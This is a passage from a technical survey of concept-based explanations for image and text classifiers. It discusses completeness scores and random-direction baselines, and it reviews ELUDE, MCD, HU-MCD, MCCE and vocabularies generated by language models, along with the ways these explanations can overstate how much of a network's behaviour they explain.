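The first four methods are within a percentage point of each other on agreement, but their probability errors range from 0.195 to 0.628, and the sparse autoencoder moves from third place to first. Some of the probability error could come from scale. If all the surrogate's class scores are too small, its probabilities spread out even when the top class is right. But rank correlation, which ignores scale, is low for every method. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that this is partly because most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts work badly on other images.

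The new order does not hold for every task. On face attribute prediction, MCD's scores had a smaller error than the sparse autoencoder's, 2.83 against 3.16. MCD also benefits from a generous definition of a concept, since each of its concepts can span several directions. Vielhaben and colleagues found that ICE needed 30 times as many single-direction concepts as MCD to reach a score of 0.5 on their own completeness measure. HU-MCD's developers used a deletion test to argue that it was more faithful than MCD, but SURF supports this only for small numbers of concepts.

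SURF applies only to the final layer, and its simplicity means it can miss information that the concepts contain. In the XOR example, ten concepts determine every answer, yet a weighted sum of them would do no better than guessing. A flexible surrogate measures how much information the concept values contain, whereas SURF measures how much a reader could work out from the explanation as presented. An auditor needs both measurements, because a large gap between them means that only a trained network can recover the answer from the concepts.

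### Enough random directions rebuild everything

The bird classifier shows how random concepts can score so well. We could call four random weighted sums of its four features "Tuesday", "loud", "velvet" and "tax". Anyone who knows the four sums can solve four equations for the four features and then compute the classifier's score exactly, whatever the sums are called.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version. For *d* activations and *k* random directions, the expected squared error of the best linear surrogate is at most

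λ × (1 − *k*/*d*) × ‖*w*‖² when *k* is below *d*, and 0 otherwise.

Here *w* holds the output's weights on the activations, and λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. With 512 activations, 256 random directions halve the bound, and 512 random directions reduce it to zero.

Even fewer random directions may be enough. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a trained network's activations tend to occupy far fewer dimensions than the layer has. If the activations fill a flat space of *m* dimensions, *m* random directions suffice for exact recovery. For example, if only the wing patch and the beak varied in the bird photographs, two nonsense concepts would be enough.

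Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, observed the effect with actual words. They used CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, and took the similarity between a photograph and a phrase as the concept value. With 512 phrases of one to five random English words, they classified the 200 bird species as accurately as with 512 attributes written by the language model GPT-3. Accuracy fell little with 256 random phrases but sharply with 64. Related phrases, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings", did worse than random words in large sets but better in small ones. Related phrases point in similar directions, so they preserve less of the activations, and their meaning helps only when the set is too small to preserve much anyway.

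Schmalwasser and colleagues found a similar result on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. Vocabularies drawn from an annotated image collection, a knowledge graph and a language model did only slightly better than the same number of random directions.

A final layer trained on the concept values can conceal wrong concepts. One experiment showed this with artificial images that each contained one object, whose shape, colour and texture determined which of 36 classes it belonged to. The researchers could therefore replace the trained layer with the correct rule. When they learned the concept vectors from unrelated abstract patterns, the trained layer was right on 100% of images and the correct rule on 21%. When an automatic object detector supplied the concept labels, the figures were 100% and 4%, and guessing gives about 3%. When they randomly corrupted a quarter of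 the correct labels, the rule was still right on 98% of images, because random mistakes largely cancel out. Applying a rule fixed in advance is an excellent check, but few real tasks have such a rule.

Even a meaningful vocabulary may not be the only one that fits. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a method that asks GPT-3 for concepts and trains a classifier on them. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one run produced 4,523 concepts and a second produced 4,380. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate (71.95% and 71.89%), but their explanations of the same image could use quite different concepts and weights.

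Sparse autoencoders need random baselines too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some on language-model activations while keeping parts of them at or near their random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 for making targeted edits to the model's behavior, compared with 0.72. One of the baselines was not wholly random, because training could still tilt each direction by up to 37 degrees. Results on artificial data also suggest that high scores can mislead. Three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features built into the data.

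### Limiting the concepts in each decision

Random directions work well when there are many of them, so one remedy is to allow only a few concepts per decision. Srivastava and colleagues introduced the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class. They compared methods, including a layer of random directions, at an NEC of 5.

The limit worked fairly well on ImageNet, where random directions reached 41.5% accuracy and VLG-CBM, the team's own method, reached 73.2%. VLG-CBM uses an object detector to check which of a language model's proposed concepts appear in each photograph. The limit was much less effective on the bird photographs. The completeness scores below apply Yeh and colleagues' formula to those results, with 0.5% as chance accuracy and 76.67% as the full model's accuracy. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic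 Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports the 76.67% figure for the same type of network on these birds.

| Concepts, five per species | Accuracy | Completeness above chance | Completeness above random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 68.91% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Label-free method | 53.51% | 0.70 | −1.98 |
| VLG-CBM | 75.79% | 0.99 | 0.89 |

A completeness score of 0.70 is misleading if random directions score 0.90. Random directions can score this high partly because the final layer can choose a different five of the 512 directions for each species. This baseline also depends heavily on the network. With CLIP instead of a network trained on birds, random directions got only 25.4% of the same species right, so researchers have to measure the baseline separately for each model.

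The 0.89 figure for VLG-CBM is too high. De Santis and colleagues put random words through the whole VLG-CBM procedure and got close to the full network's accuracy with only one or two concepts per decision. The procedure assigns each concept to particular species and labels it only on photographs of those species, so any word assigned to the cardinal becomes a cardinal detector. When the team labelled every concept on all the photographs, accuracy fell substantially for both random and real concepts. A fair baseline has to go through every step that the real concepts do, including the labelling.

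De Santis and colleagues also refined the limit. An NEC of 5 restricts a three-class model to 15 concepts in all, even though photographs of a single class may vary widely. Their Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC) instead counts the fewest concepts needed to make up a set share, such as 95%, of the total contribution to a class score for one image. If four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the first two cover 90% and the first three 96%, so the NCC is 3. They report the average over images and classes.

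The team's own models use concepts from a sparse autoencoder, which a language model names and labels. At an NCC of 5, they classified 73.7% of the birds correctly, three points below the full network. Real concepts clearly beat random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the advantage disappeared by about 10. Even at a low NCC, random words did far better than chance, and De Santis and colleagues say that limiting the NCC does not eliminate the problem.

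The limit has to apply during training. Srivastava and colleagues took bird models trained without the limit and kept only the five largest weights per species, as one would for a short explanation. This changed 49% of the label-free model's decisions and 98% of the decisions by Yan and colleagues' model. It changed 0.12% of the decisions by VLG-CBM, which was trained with the limit.

A model can use a small number of concepts without losing much accuracy. *AnyBottle* (2026) presents a method that varies the number of concepts with the task and matches the original network's accuracy. On five of six datasets, the method used between 16 and 60 times fewer concepts than a linear probe on the same sparse autoencoder features. But choosing a few concepts from a large dictionary makes it easy to find some that work by chance, so the appropriate comparison is with an equally large random dictionary.

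### Predicting an output without causing it

A concept can score above every random baseline and still have no effect on the output. Suppose a model scores restaurant reviews from the food alone, giving +2 if the food is good and −2 if it is bad. Service is good in half the reviews and matches the food in 80% of them. If the vocabulary contains only "service", the best surrogate agrees with the model on 80% of reviews, and the completeness score is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Yet changing only the service in a review would never change the model's score.

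A linear surrogate also puts a false number on the effect. Code good as +1 and bad as −1, so that the correlation between food and service is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The estimated weight for service is then its true weight plus the weight of the missing concept times the correlation:

0 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.2

Going from bad to good service appears to raise the score by 2.4, but the true effect is zero. Adding "food" to the vocabulary gives the correct weights, 2 for food and 0 for service. The surrogate without "food" is still useful for predicting the model's scores on similar reviews, but if food and service became unrelated, its completeness would fall from 0.6 to 0 even though the model hadn't changed.

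Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, tackle the case where nobody has labelled the missing concept. Their Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer starts from a language model's internal representation of each review, *H*, which presumably contains the missing information. It removes whatever the labelled concepts *C* can predict linearly, leaving

pseudo-concepts = (*I* − *P*)*H*, where *P* = *C*(*C*ᵀ*C*)⁻¹*C*ᵀ and *I* is the identity matrix.

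The pseudo-concepts are uncorrelated with the labelled ones. A linear surrogate then uses both to predict the model's output.

In the restaurant example, the pseudo-concept would be food − 0.6 × service, and the fitted surrogate would be

1.2 × service + 2 × (food − 0.6 × service)

This equals 2 × food, so it predicts every score perfectly, but the weight for service is still 1.2. The bias came from the part of "food" that overlaps with "service", and the method removes exactly that part. The same holds for any ordinary least-squares fit, because adding inputs uncorrelated with the existing ones leaves the existing weights unchanged.

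The method can nevertheless reduce the measured error. It estimates the effect of changing a concept by subtracting the model's actual score for the original review from the surrogate's prediction after the change. The model gives a review with good food and good service a score of 2. If the service turns bad, a surrogate without the pseudo-concept predicts −1.2, so the apparent effect is −3.2. With the pseudo-concept held fixed, the prediction is −0.4 and the apparent effect is −2.4. The second estimate is closer to the true effect of zero only because the surrogate with the pseudo-concept predicts the original review better.

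Gao and Chen's results fit this reading. They used the CEBaB restaurant reviews, hid one or two of the four labelled aspects, and compared their estimates with the effects of human edits. For BERT, their method's average error was 1.02 with two aspects hidden and 0.99 with one, against 1.29 and 1.10 for a simpler method without pseudo-concepts. A rival method trained on pairs of original and edited reviews did about as well, at 1.01 and 0.98, so Gao and Chen's method has the practical advantage of not needing such pairs. Gao and Chen acknowledge that they tested only one dataset, and their analysis assumes that the model's output is a weighted sum of concepts.

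Better statistics cannot fully replace changing one concept and observing the output. For text, a person can rewrite the sentence about the service and leave the rest alone, which avoids most of the unnatural inputs that deletion tests create. Editing text this way is slow, and Gao and Chen knew of no public dataset besides CEBaB with the edited examples this requires.

### What a score has to report

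A completeness score is hard to interpret without the surrogate, the number of concepts, the baseline, the data and the target. The film-review result of Yeh and colleagues, a score of 0.97 from four concepts, shows what each of these adds:

| Detail | Film-review score | What a reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | A trained two-layer network with 500 hidden units | The score with a fixed weighted sum |
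| Number of concepts | Four, each measured on every ten-word passage | How many of the resulting values affect a typical decision |
| Baseline | Random guessing, 50% | The score of four random directions |
| Data | 12,500 test reviews from IMDB | The score on reviews from another source |
| Target | The true labels | Agreement with the network's own answers |

Adding the random baseline would take little compute, because each set of four random directions requires training only a new *g*. If these sets scored around 0.5, most of the discovered concepts' 0.97 would be due to the concepts themselves. If they scored 0.95, the 0.97 would be little evidence that words like "awful" and "excellent" explain the classifier.

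## How much of an image classifier do labelled concepts explain?

An algorithm found the four film-review concepts by searching for a complete set. It is harder to explain a network using concepts that people labelled in advance, with no particular network in mind. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran an early test of such concepts in 2022 with ELUDE (Explanation via Labelled and Unlabelled Decomposition). Their surrogate is a plain weighted sum, and they scored it by how often its answer matched the network's. Using six everyday words, it matched nearly all of a network's answers to an easy question, but using 29 words, it matched fewer than half of the answers to a harder one.

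### How ELUDE imitates a network

The network was a ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. To explain it, the team used ADE20k, a separate collection of photographs in which people had marked the objects and their parts. They fitted the surrogate to the network's outputs on 11,839 of these photographs and tested it on 3,947 others. The concepts were the 112 objects and parts that appeared in at least 150 of the photographs used for fitting.

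The surrogate represents each photograph as a list of 112 ones and zeros, where a one means that an attribute such as "sky" or "bed" is visible. It scores each possible answer by adding up the weights of the attributes present, and picks the answer with the highest score. During training, a penalty on large weights pushes most of them to zero, which keeps the explanation short.

A second stage brings in the network's own activations just before the final layer. The full surrogate is

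class scores = *W* × attributes + *V* × *U* × activations

The first stage fixes the attribute weights *W*. In the second stage, *U* selects a few directions in the activations, and *V* maps them to corrections to the class scores. The number of directions is the rank of the remainder. The order matters because the activations alone could account for all of the class scores. If both parts were trained together, the second could copy the network's final layer, leaving nothing for the attributes to explain.

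The team also measured a ceiling, the best agreement a linear model could reach on these photographs, by fitting such a model to all the activations and counting how often it matched the network. The ceiling is below 100% even though the network computes its answers from the same activations. One likely reason is that the linear model was trained on a limited number of photographs from a different collection. Another is that the team merged the 365 scenes into larger groups for some tests, and a weighted sum may not capture a merged group exactly.

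### From two possible answers to 365

When the task was only to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, the attributes alone matched 95.7% of the network's answers, against an upper limit of 97.7%. Only six attributes kept a non-zero weight. Sky (+2.14), tree (+1.44) and building (+0.87) counted towards outdoors, while floor (−1.59), wall (−1.32) and ceiling (−0.61) counted towards indoors.

A reader can calculate this surrogate's predictions by hand. Without any constant term, a park with sky and trees scores 3.58, and a bedroom with a floor, walls and a ceiling scores −3.52. A tiled courtyard with sky, a floor and walls scores −0.77, so the surrogate would classify it as indoors.

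With 16 groups of scenes, the attributes matched only 46.2% of the network's answers, against a ceiling of 78.0%. The match rate differed greatly between groups. For each group, the table shows how often the surrogate put a photograph there when the network did.

| Scene group | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Home or hotel | 99.0% |
| Commercial buildings and towns | 93.5% |
| Water, ice and snow | 60.6% |
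| Forest, field and jungle | 40.2% |
| Workplace | 14.2% |
| Shopping and dining | 12.4% |
| Three further groups | 3.2% to 6.5% |
| Seven further groups | 0% |

The seven groups that the surrogate never recovered include indoor sports, industrial sites, and mountains, deserts and sky. The vocabulary contained both "mountain" and "sky", so missing words can't be the whole reason. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that ADE20k has many more photographs of homes and hotels than of some other places. A surrogate with little evidence does best by predicting a common group, and the penalty on weights makes it harder to learn which attributes indicate a rare one. For indoor sports, the only attribute with any weight was "sky", and its weight was negative. The failure to recover these groups therefore partly reflects the explanation data and the penalty, and doesn't prove that the network recognises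 mountains by something nobody can name.

The team used a larger vocabulary of 660 attributes for all 365 scenes, but this did not make up for the finer distinctions between scenes. Of the 121 scenes that the network chose more than 25 times each, the surrogate never recovered 46, including arcades and the outsides of hotels. It recovered more than 80% of the cases for only eight scenes, such as bedrooms, kitchens and highways.

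### Eight dimensions without names

Adding four unlabelled dimensions to the 16-group surrogate raised its agreement with the network above 70%, and adding eight raised it above 75%, close to the ceiling. Eight is half of the maximum, since a linear model that produces 16 scores never needs more than 16 dimensions, though it is small compared with the hundreds of activations the dimensions come from. For the 365 scenes, the surrogate needed 32 unlabelled dimensions to pass 65% and 64 to pass 70%.

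A low rank means that the missing part of the surrogate fits into a few directions, but each direction need not stand for one idea. The team looked at the photographs with the highest and lowest values on each direction. With only one or two directions, they saw no common theme. With four, photographs of castle-like buildings had the highest values on one direction, and photographs of people eating had the lowest values on another. With eight, they could identify shop windows and golf courses.

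The unlabelled directions can also carry information about labelled objects. They might add "bowling alley" to the explanation, or they might correct a poor weight for "mountain". Heat maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that most affect a score, suggest that the remainder depends somewhat less on labelled objects than the whole network does. The maps' average overlap with those objects was 6.5% for the remainder and 8.8% for the whole network.

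The team split the network into 14 classifiers, each of which distinguished the scenes within a single group. Directions learned from the 16-group task helped explain these classifiers more than random directions did, which is better evidence that the learned directions are useful for more than one task.

Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that someone could misuse a low rank to claim that a model or a list of attributes is interpretable enough. This matters for the bone-age network because a single direction could be enough to represent a hospital tag.

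### Bird labels and a model built on them

The team then studied Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck model, which identifies bird species from 112 attributes. A surrogate using human labels for those attributes matched only 29.4% of the model's answers. One reason is that the model's concept values carry more information than a yes or no. The surrogate also relied on different attributes. On average, only two of its ten most important attributes for each species were also in the model's top ten.

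For an ordinary ResNet18 trained on the same bird photographs, a surrogate using only the labels matched 26.6% of the network's answers. This is slightly lower than for the bottleneck model, but with about 1,160 test photographs the gap could be chance. The models differed more clearly in how many unlabelled dimensions the surrogate needed to exceed 80%, with eight for the bottleneck model and 32 for the ordinary network.

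Both percentages are far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 species. They may underestimate how much of the models' behavior the labels explain, because the surrogates learned from only about 3,500 photographs, or about 17 per species.

### Two older percentages

Ramaswamy and colleagues cite figures of 52.9% and 65.9% for two earlier methods, but these are not comparable with their own. Neither is a share of the network's answers, and 65.9% is the part that its method failed to explain.

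The 52.9% comes from a method for labelling single units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) gathered images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. For each unit, they found the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the area of each concept. The score is the area where the two overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. If a unit's top activations cover 100 pixels, a lamp covers 160 and the overlap is 10, the score is 10 ÷ 250, or 4%. They counted any score above 4% as a match.

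The team's own experiment shows why the number of matches does not measure behavior. They rotated the activations of a 256-unit layer in AlexNet, an early image classifier, replacing each unit with a mixture of all of them without losing information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, but the network can still give all the same answers because the next layer can reverse the rotation exactly. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues also retrained the upper layers from scratch, and the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

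*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) also objects that a unit's match with a concept does not show whether the unit contributes to the prediction. Researchers can test this by switching units off. Bau, Zhu and colleagues did so in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), using a scene classifier with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%.

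When the researchers kept only the 20 most important units and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%. A small part of the layer therefore accounts for most of the accuracy on this class. But the researchers chose the 20 units by their effect on accuracy, not by their labels, so the result doesn't measure how much of that accuracy the labels explain.

The 65.9% comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*. Their method explains the weights that a network uses to compute a class score. It rebuilds this list of weights, *w*, from concept vectors *q*:

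*w* = *s*₁*q*₁ + *s*₂*q*₂ + … + *r*

The amounts *s* cannot be negative, and *r* is the residual. In one prediction of "living room", walls contributed 24.8% of the score, a sofa 9.3% and a table 6.25%, while 40.2% had no label. With 660 concepts, the mean residual for a ResNet50 scene classifier was 65.9%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that their concepts left most of the network's behavior unexplained, and that some of it might not match any natural human concept.

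The 65.9% isn't comparable with ELUDE's figures, even as a measure of what is missing. The paper's equations suggest that it is the length of *r* divided by the length of *w*. In the hypothetical bird classifier, the weights are 3, 1, 0 and 1, and the last belongs to the feature that nobody can name. Leaving out that feature gives a residual of 1 ÷ √11, or 30%, although the feature accounts for only 5% of the variance in the score. The ban on negative amounts may also enlarge the residual, because it prevents this method from counting a bed as evidence against "workplace", which ELUDE can do.

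### Complete concepts and recognisable ones

MCD also explains a class's weights, but with concepts that it finds itself. Vielhaben and colleagues take the activations from many patches of photographs and group those that can be rebuilt from one another. The main directions of each group become a concept. The completeness score is then

1 − (length of the part of *w* outside all the concepts)² ÷ (length of *w*)²

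Squaring the lengths makes the result look better. A class with a 65.9% residual by length would score 0.57 here.

Vielhaben and colleagues compared three networks using five concepts for the class "beach wagon", a type of car. The score was 0.89 for a standard ResNet50, 0.84 for the vision transformer Swin, and 0.49 for a ResNet50 trained with an improved procedure. The newer ResNet50 was more accurate than the older one across ten test classes (84% against 80%), but its activations were harder to summarise. Thirty concepts per class covered less of its weights than three did in the older version. A result for one network may therefore not hold even for a network of the same design trained differently.

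Five concepts can also involve many directions. To reach a score of 0.5 on the newer network, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts. Each had about 44 directions, for a total of about 212 of the 2,048 available. The same number of random directions would cover about a tenth of the squared length, so MCD clearly finds directions that matter. But a short name for one of these concepts, such as "windows", summarises about 44 numbers.

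Vielhaben and colleagues did not steer MCD towards familiar concepts, because doing so might make a network look easier to understand than it is. They accepted that the results could confuse non-experts. In 2025, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues tried to make the concepts clearer in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. Their version, HU-MCD, first divides each photograph with the Segment Anything Model, which learned from examples marked by people to outline objects. It then groups the pieces by their activations and scores the groups as MCD does.

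The team tested the concepts on 41 people. Each person saw photographs with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts the region belonged to. There were five examples each from HU-MCD, MCD and ACE.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted region matched to the right concept | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts rated recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Concepts rated recognisable and given a distinct description | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |

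Guessing one concept at random would be right 20% of the time, so people did only modestly better than chance with MCD. They often recognised its concepts individually but could not tell them apart. The team excluded participants who scored below 20%, which may have raised all the results a little, but not enough to explain HU-MCD's advantage.

The test shows that people can sort HU-MCD's pictures into the right groups, but not that they can predict what the network will do. It also doesn't settle whether clearer concepts must be less complete. Grobrügge and colleagues found no such trade-off in their deletion tests, but they didn't compare the two methods' completeness scores, which would be the most direct comparison.

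HU-MCD looks for objects, which limits what it can find. It ignores regions that cover less than 1% of the photograph, so it could miss a small hospital tag. It could also miss a blur over the whole background, which has no outline to detect. But it identified human hands as a concept for the class "tailed frog", and a list of frog attributes would probably have left them out.

### Automatic labels and vision transformers

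More recent methods agree with image classifiers far more often than ELUDE, which agreed 46.2% of the time. The best four in Kumar and Ahuja's comparison agreed about 99% of the time. But those methods discovered their concepts in the network's own activations, and the images showed objects instead of scenes, so the higher figure doesn't mean that human labels now explain twice as much.

Researchers can now also label concepts automatically with vision-language models, which connect images and text. They no longer need thousands of hand-marked photographs, but the automatic labels contain systematic errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared automatic labels with correct ones, including human labels for 50 bird attributes. For every labelling model they tested, the errors correlated with the activations of the network being explained.

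Labelling errors can make an explanation look better than it is. If a labelling model marks "webbed feet" whenever an image contains water, and the classifier uses water to recognise ducks, an accurate surrogate will wrongly attribute the classifier's duck predictions to webbed feet.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) describes a method that starts from named concepts and learns a direction in the activations for each. In convolutional networks such as ResNet, the concepts appeared on the right parts of objects. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which cuts a photograph into patches and exchanges information among them at every layer, the concepts spread across the image and often appeared on the background or the object's outline. A few colours and textures, such as "yellow peel" on a banana, still appeared in the right place.

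The method may be at fault rather than the network. ViT-B/16 gathers the information for its answer in a separate summary position, while the method reads the patches. Swin has no such position and averages its patches, so Vielhaben and colleagues could analyse it the same way as a ResNet. For transformers like ViT-B/16, the 2026 paper calls for a method that follows the summary position. Until one exists, a high completeness score for such a network would need a check on where each concept appears, because "beak" could predict the answer well even if its value came from the sky behind the bird.

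## Who chooses the concepts, and what do they miss?

Researchers usually take an existing list of concepts or pick a procedure for making one, rather than write one for the network they want to explain. That choice limits which concepts an explanation can include before anyone has looked at the network. ELUDE, for example, never recovered seven of its 16 scene groups, partly because it borrowed its photographs and labels from a project with other aims.

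### Attributes that people list

The bird photographs in Koh and colleagues' experiments come with 312 yes-or-no attributes. The dataset's creators chose the attributes, and crowd workers judged which ones each photograph showed. De Santis and colleagues note that a single worker without bird expertise judged each attribute, although some are hard to judge, such as whether a belly is red or rufous (reddish brown).

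Koh and colleagues then kept only the 112 attributes that are typical of at least ten species. This avoids attributes with very few examples, but it also discards any mark that few species share, and such a mark may be what identifies a bird.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used this bird dataset. The next most popular dataset appeared in 22. Eight of the ten most popular datasets contain concepts that are a matter of opinion. New concept lists are rare because each added concept requires another round of labelling for the whole dataset.

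A list of concepts also depends on which examples its makers saw. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated this with pictures of two types of cartoon robots. Whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat helps determine its type, and the feet come in ten shapes. The simulated annotators saw six of the shapes and listed each as its own concept, but left out the general distinction between pointy and flat.

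In the test, 40% of the robots had feet of an unlisted shape. Even when the researchers replaced every predicted concept value with the true one, the bottleneck model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. Correction could not help because all six concepts about feet were truly absent from these robots, and no concept on the list recorded that their feet were pointy. When the list included the general concept, the model classified 91% of these robots and 93% of the others correctly.

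### Labels borrowed from another dataset

To explain a trained network, researchers usually run it on a probe dataset, a collection of images that already has concept labels. *Network Dissection* uses the most common one, Broden, which combines four older collections and covers about 1,200 concepts. The people who built those collections chose the concepts, often for tasks such as outlining objects, so the explanation cannot include anything they had no reason to label.

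*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the choice of concept dataset matters. The study explained the same ResNet18 scene classifier with two parts of the Broden dataset, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). For each scene, it fitted a weighted sum of concepts to the network's predictions. With ADE20k, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. "Dog" was also an important concept for cornfields when Pascal was used.

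The choice of dataset also changed the labels given to single neurons. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels from ADE20k and Pascal. One was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. A neuron can respond to several things, but the label from one dataset usually fell below the matching threshold in the other.

Concept vectors did not transfer between datasets either. The team trained vectors for 32 concepts on each dataset and measured the cosine similarity between the two vectors for each concept, which is 1 for identical directions and averages 0 for random ones. The average was below 0.1, even though the vectors detected their concepts well within their own dataset. One likely cause is that the same concept appears in different surroundings in each dataset. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images, so a "dog" vector is trained to separate dogs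 from different backgrounds in each. Some of the difference may also be noise in the fitting, which could be measured by comparing vectors trained on two halves of the same dataset.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. They concede that this is hard to do because few labelled datasets exist.

### Concepts that are harder than the answer

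Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network first recognises the fixtures and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the fixtures are easier for networks to recognise than the room. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts and scored both concepts and scenes by normalised average precision, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks images that contain something above images that don't, adjusted for how common it is.

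The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For the birds, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that best explained it scored between 9.6% ("screen door") and 39.9% ("toilet"). For each of the ten scenes the team examined, at least one of the concepts that best explained the scene was harder to learn than the scene itself.

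An explanation can be correct even if its concepts are hard to learn, because several weak cues can together support a strong conclusion. If three independent cues each point to the right answer 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a correct explanation must use concepts that are easy to learn. Their comparison of how well scenes and concepts are learned also favours the scenes, since all the scene classifier's layers were trained on scenes, while each concept got only a linear classifier on top of fixed features. Still, a network that detects screen doors so poorly is unlikely to be relying on them, and "screen door" in an explanation probably stands in for something else.

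### How many concepts people can use

The same team asked 125 people on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk to work with concept explanations. Each participant saw ten photographs. Three groups, given 8, 16 or 32 concepts, ticked the ones present in each photograph, and the interface turned the ticks into scores for four possible scenes. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each scene.

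| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the concepts present that people noticed | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Model's answer identified | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

The researchers chose only photographs for which the explanation gives the model's answer when the ticks match the dataset's labels. The explanation therefore had complete fidelity on these photographs, and a participant whose ticks all matched the labels would have scored 100%. When people had to recognise the concepts themselves, they scored about 64%, barely above the 60% for plain examples. Completeness scores don't measure this loss, because they use concept values from a computer.

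Participants also chose between explanations of different lengths after seeing how often each was correct. 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore advise against using more than 32. This limit is based on preference, since no group tried to work with 64 concepts and accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32. It applies to the concepts a person must check for one explanation, which can come from a larger vocabulary.

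### Lists written by a language model

A language model can write a list of concepts for any task within minutes. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* asks GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things people commonly see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) reuse these three questions in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. The researcher chooses the questions and a few sample answers, such as "orange fins" for a goldfish, and the language model then answers from the class name, without access to the photographs or the network.

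Three filters then shorten the list by deleting concepts longer than 30 characters, concepts too similar to a class name, and near-duplicates of concepts already kept. Each filter is sensible but can remove useful concepts. The length filter would delete "Bone spur on the inner edge of the knee", which has 39 characters. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) raises the limit to 50 characters for a chest x-ray task. The second filter prevents circular explanations, but if a network recognised ambulances by the word painted on them, the filter would probably delete the concept describing that word.

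Much of a generated vocabulary depends on chance. Shi and colleagues generated a vocabulary for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 five times, and each time the filters removed about a third of the concepts. They matched concepts with similar meanings across runs. On average, the matched concepts made up 48% of the distinct concepts in a pair of lists. For two lists of equal length, this means about 35% of each list had no counterpart in the other.

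After the filters, another model has to find the remaining concepts in the images, and this step removes more of them. The x-ray method uses a model that compares text with x-rays, and drops any concept whose similarity to every training image is below 0.2. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a similar pruning of concepts that contribute little to any class. Such pruning removes both concepts that never occur in the images and concepts that do occur but that CLIP fails to detect.

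Shi and colleagues label their images with an object detector, and they tested whether it could recognize relations and activities. They took 236 phrases that were true of a photograph and paired each with a false one about the same objects, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee". The detector chose the true phrase in 53.8% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. It accepted 97% of the false phrases. GPT-4o chose the true phrase in 82.6% of pairs, but it had also written the phrases, which gave it an advantage. With such a detector, a concept list can include "jumping" while the values for that concept record only that the photograph contains a dog and a frisbee.

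Accuracy may not reveal that a list of concepts matches an expert's list poorly. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) compares a language model's list of adjectives for recognising hate speech with a list from experts. The model's list contained only 23.8% of the experts' adjectives, even counting synonyms, yet its classification scores were only 0.3% lower on one dataset and 1.9% lower on the other. Perhaps many different lists describe hate speech equally well. But random English words also worked well for classifying birds, so similar scores can't show that the language model found the concepts that matter to an expert.

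### Mining 33,000 concepts from text

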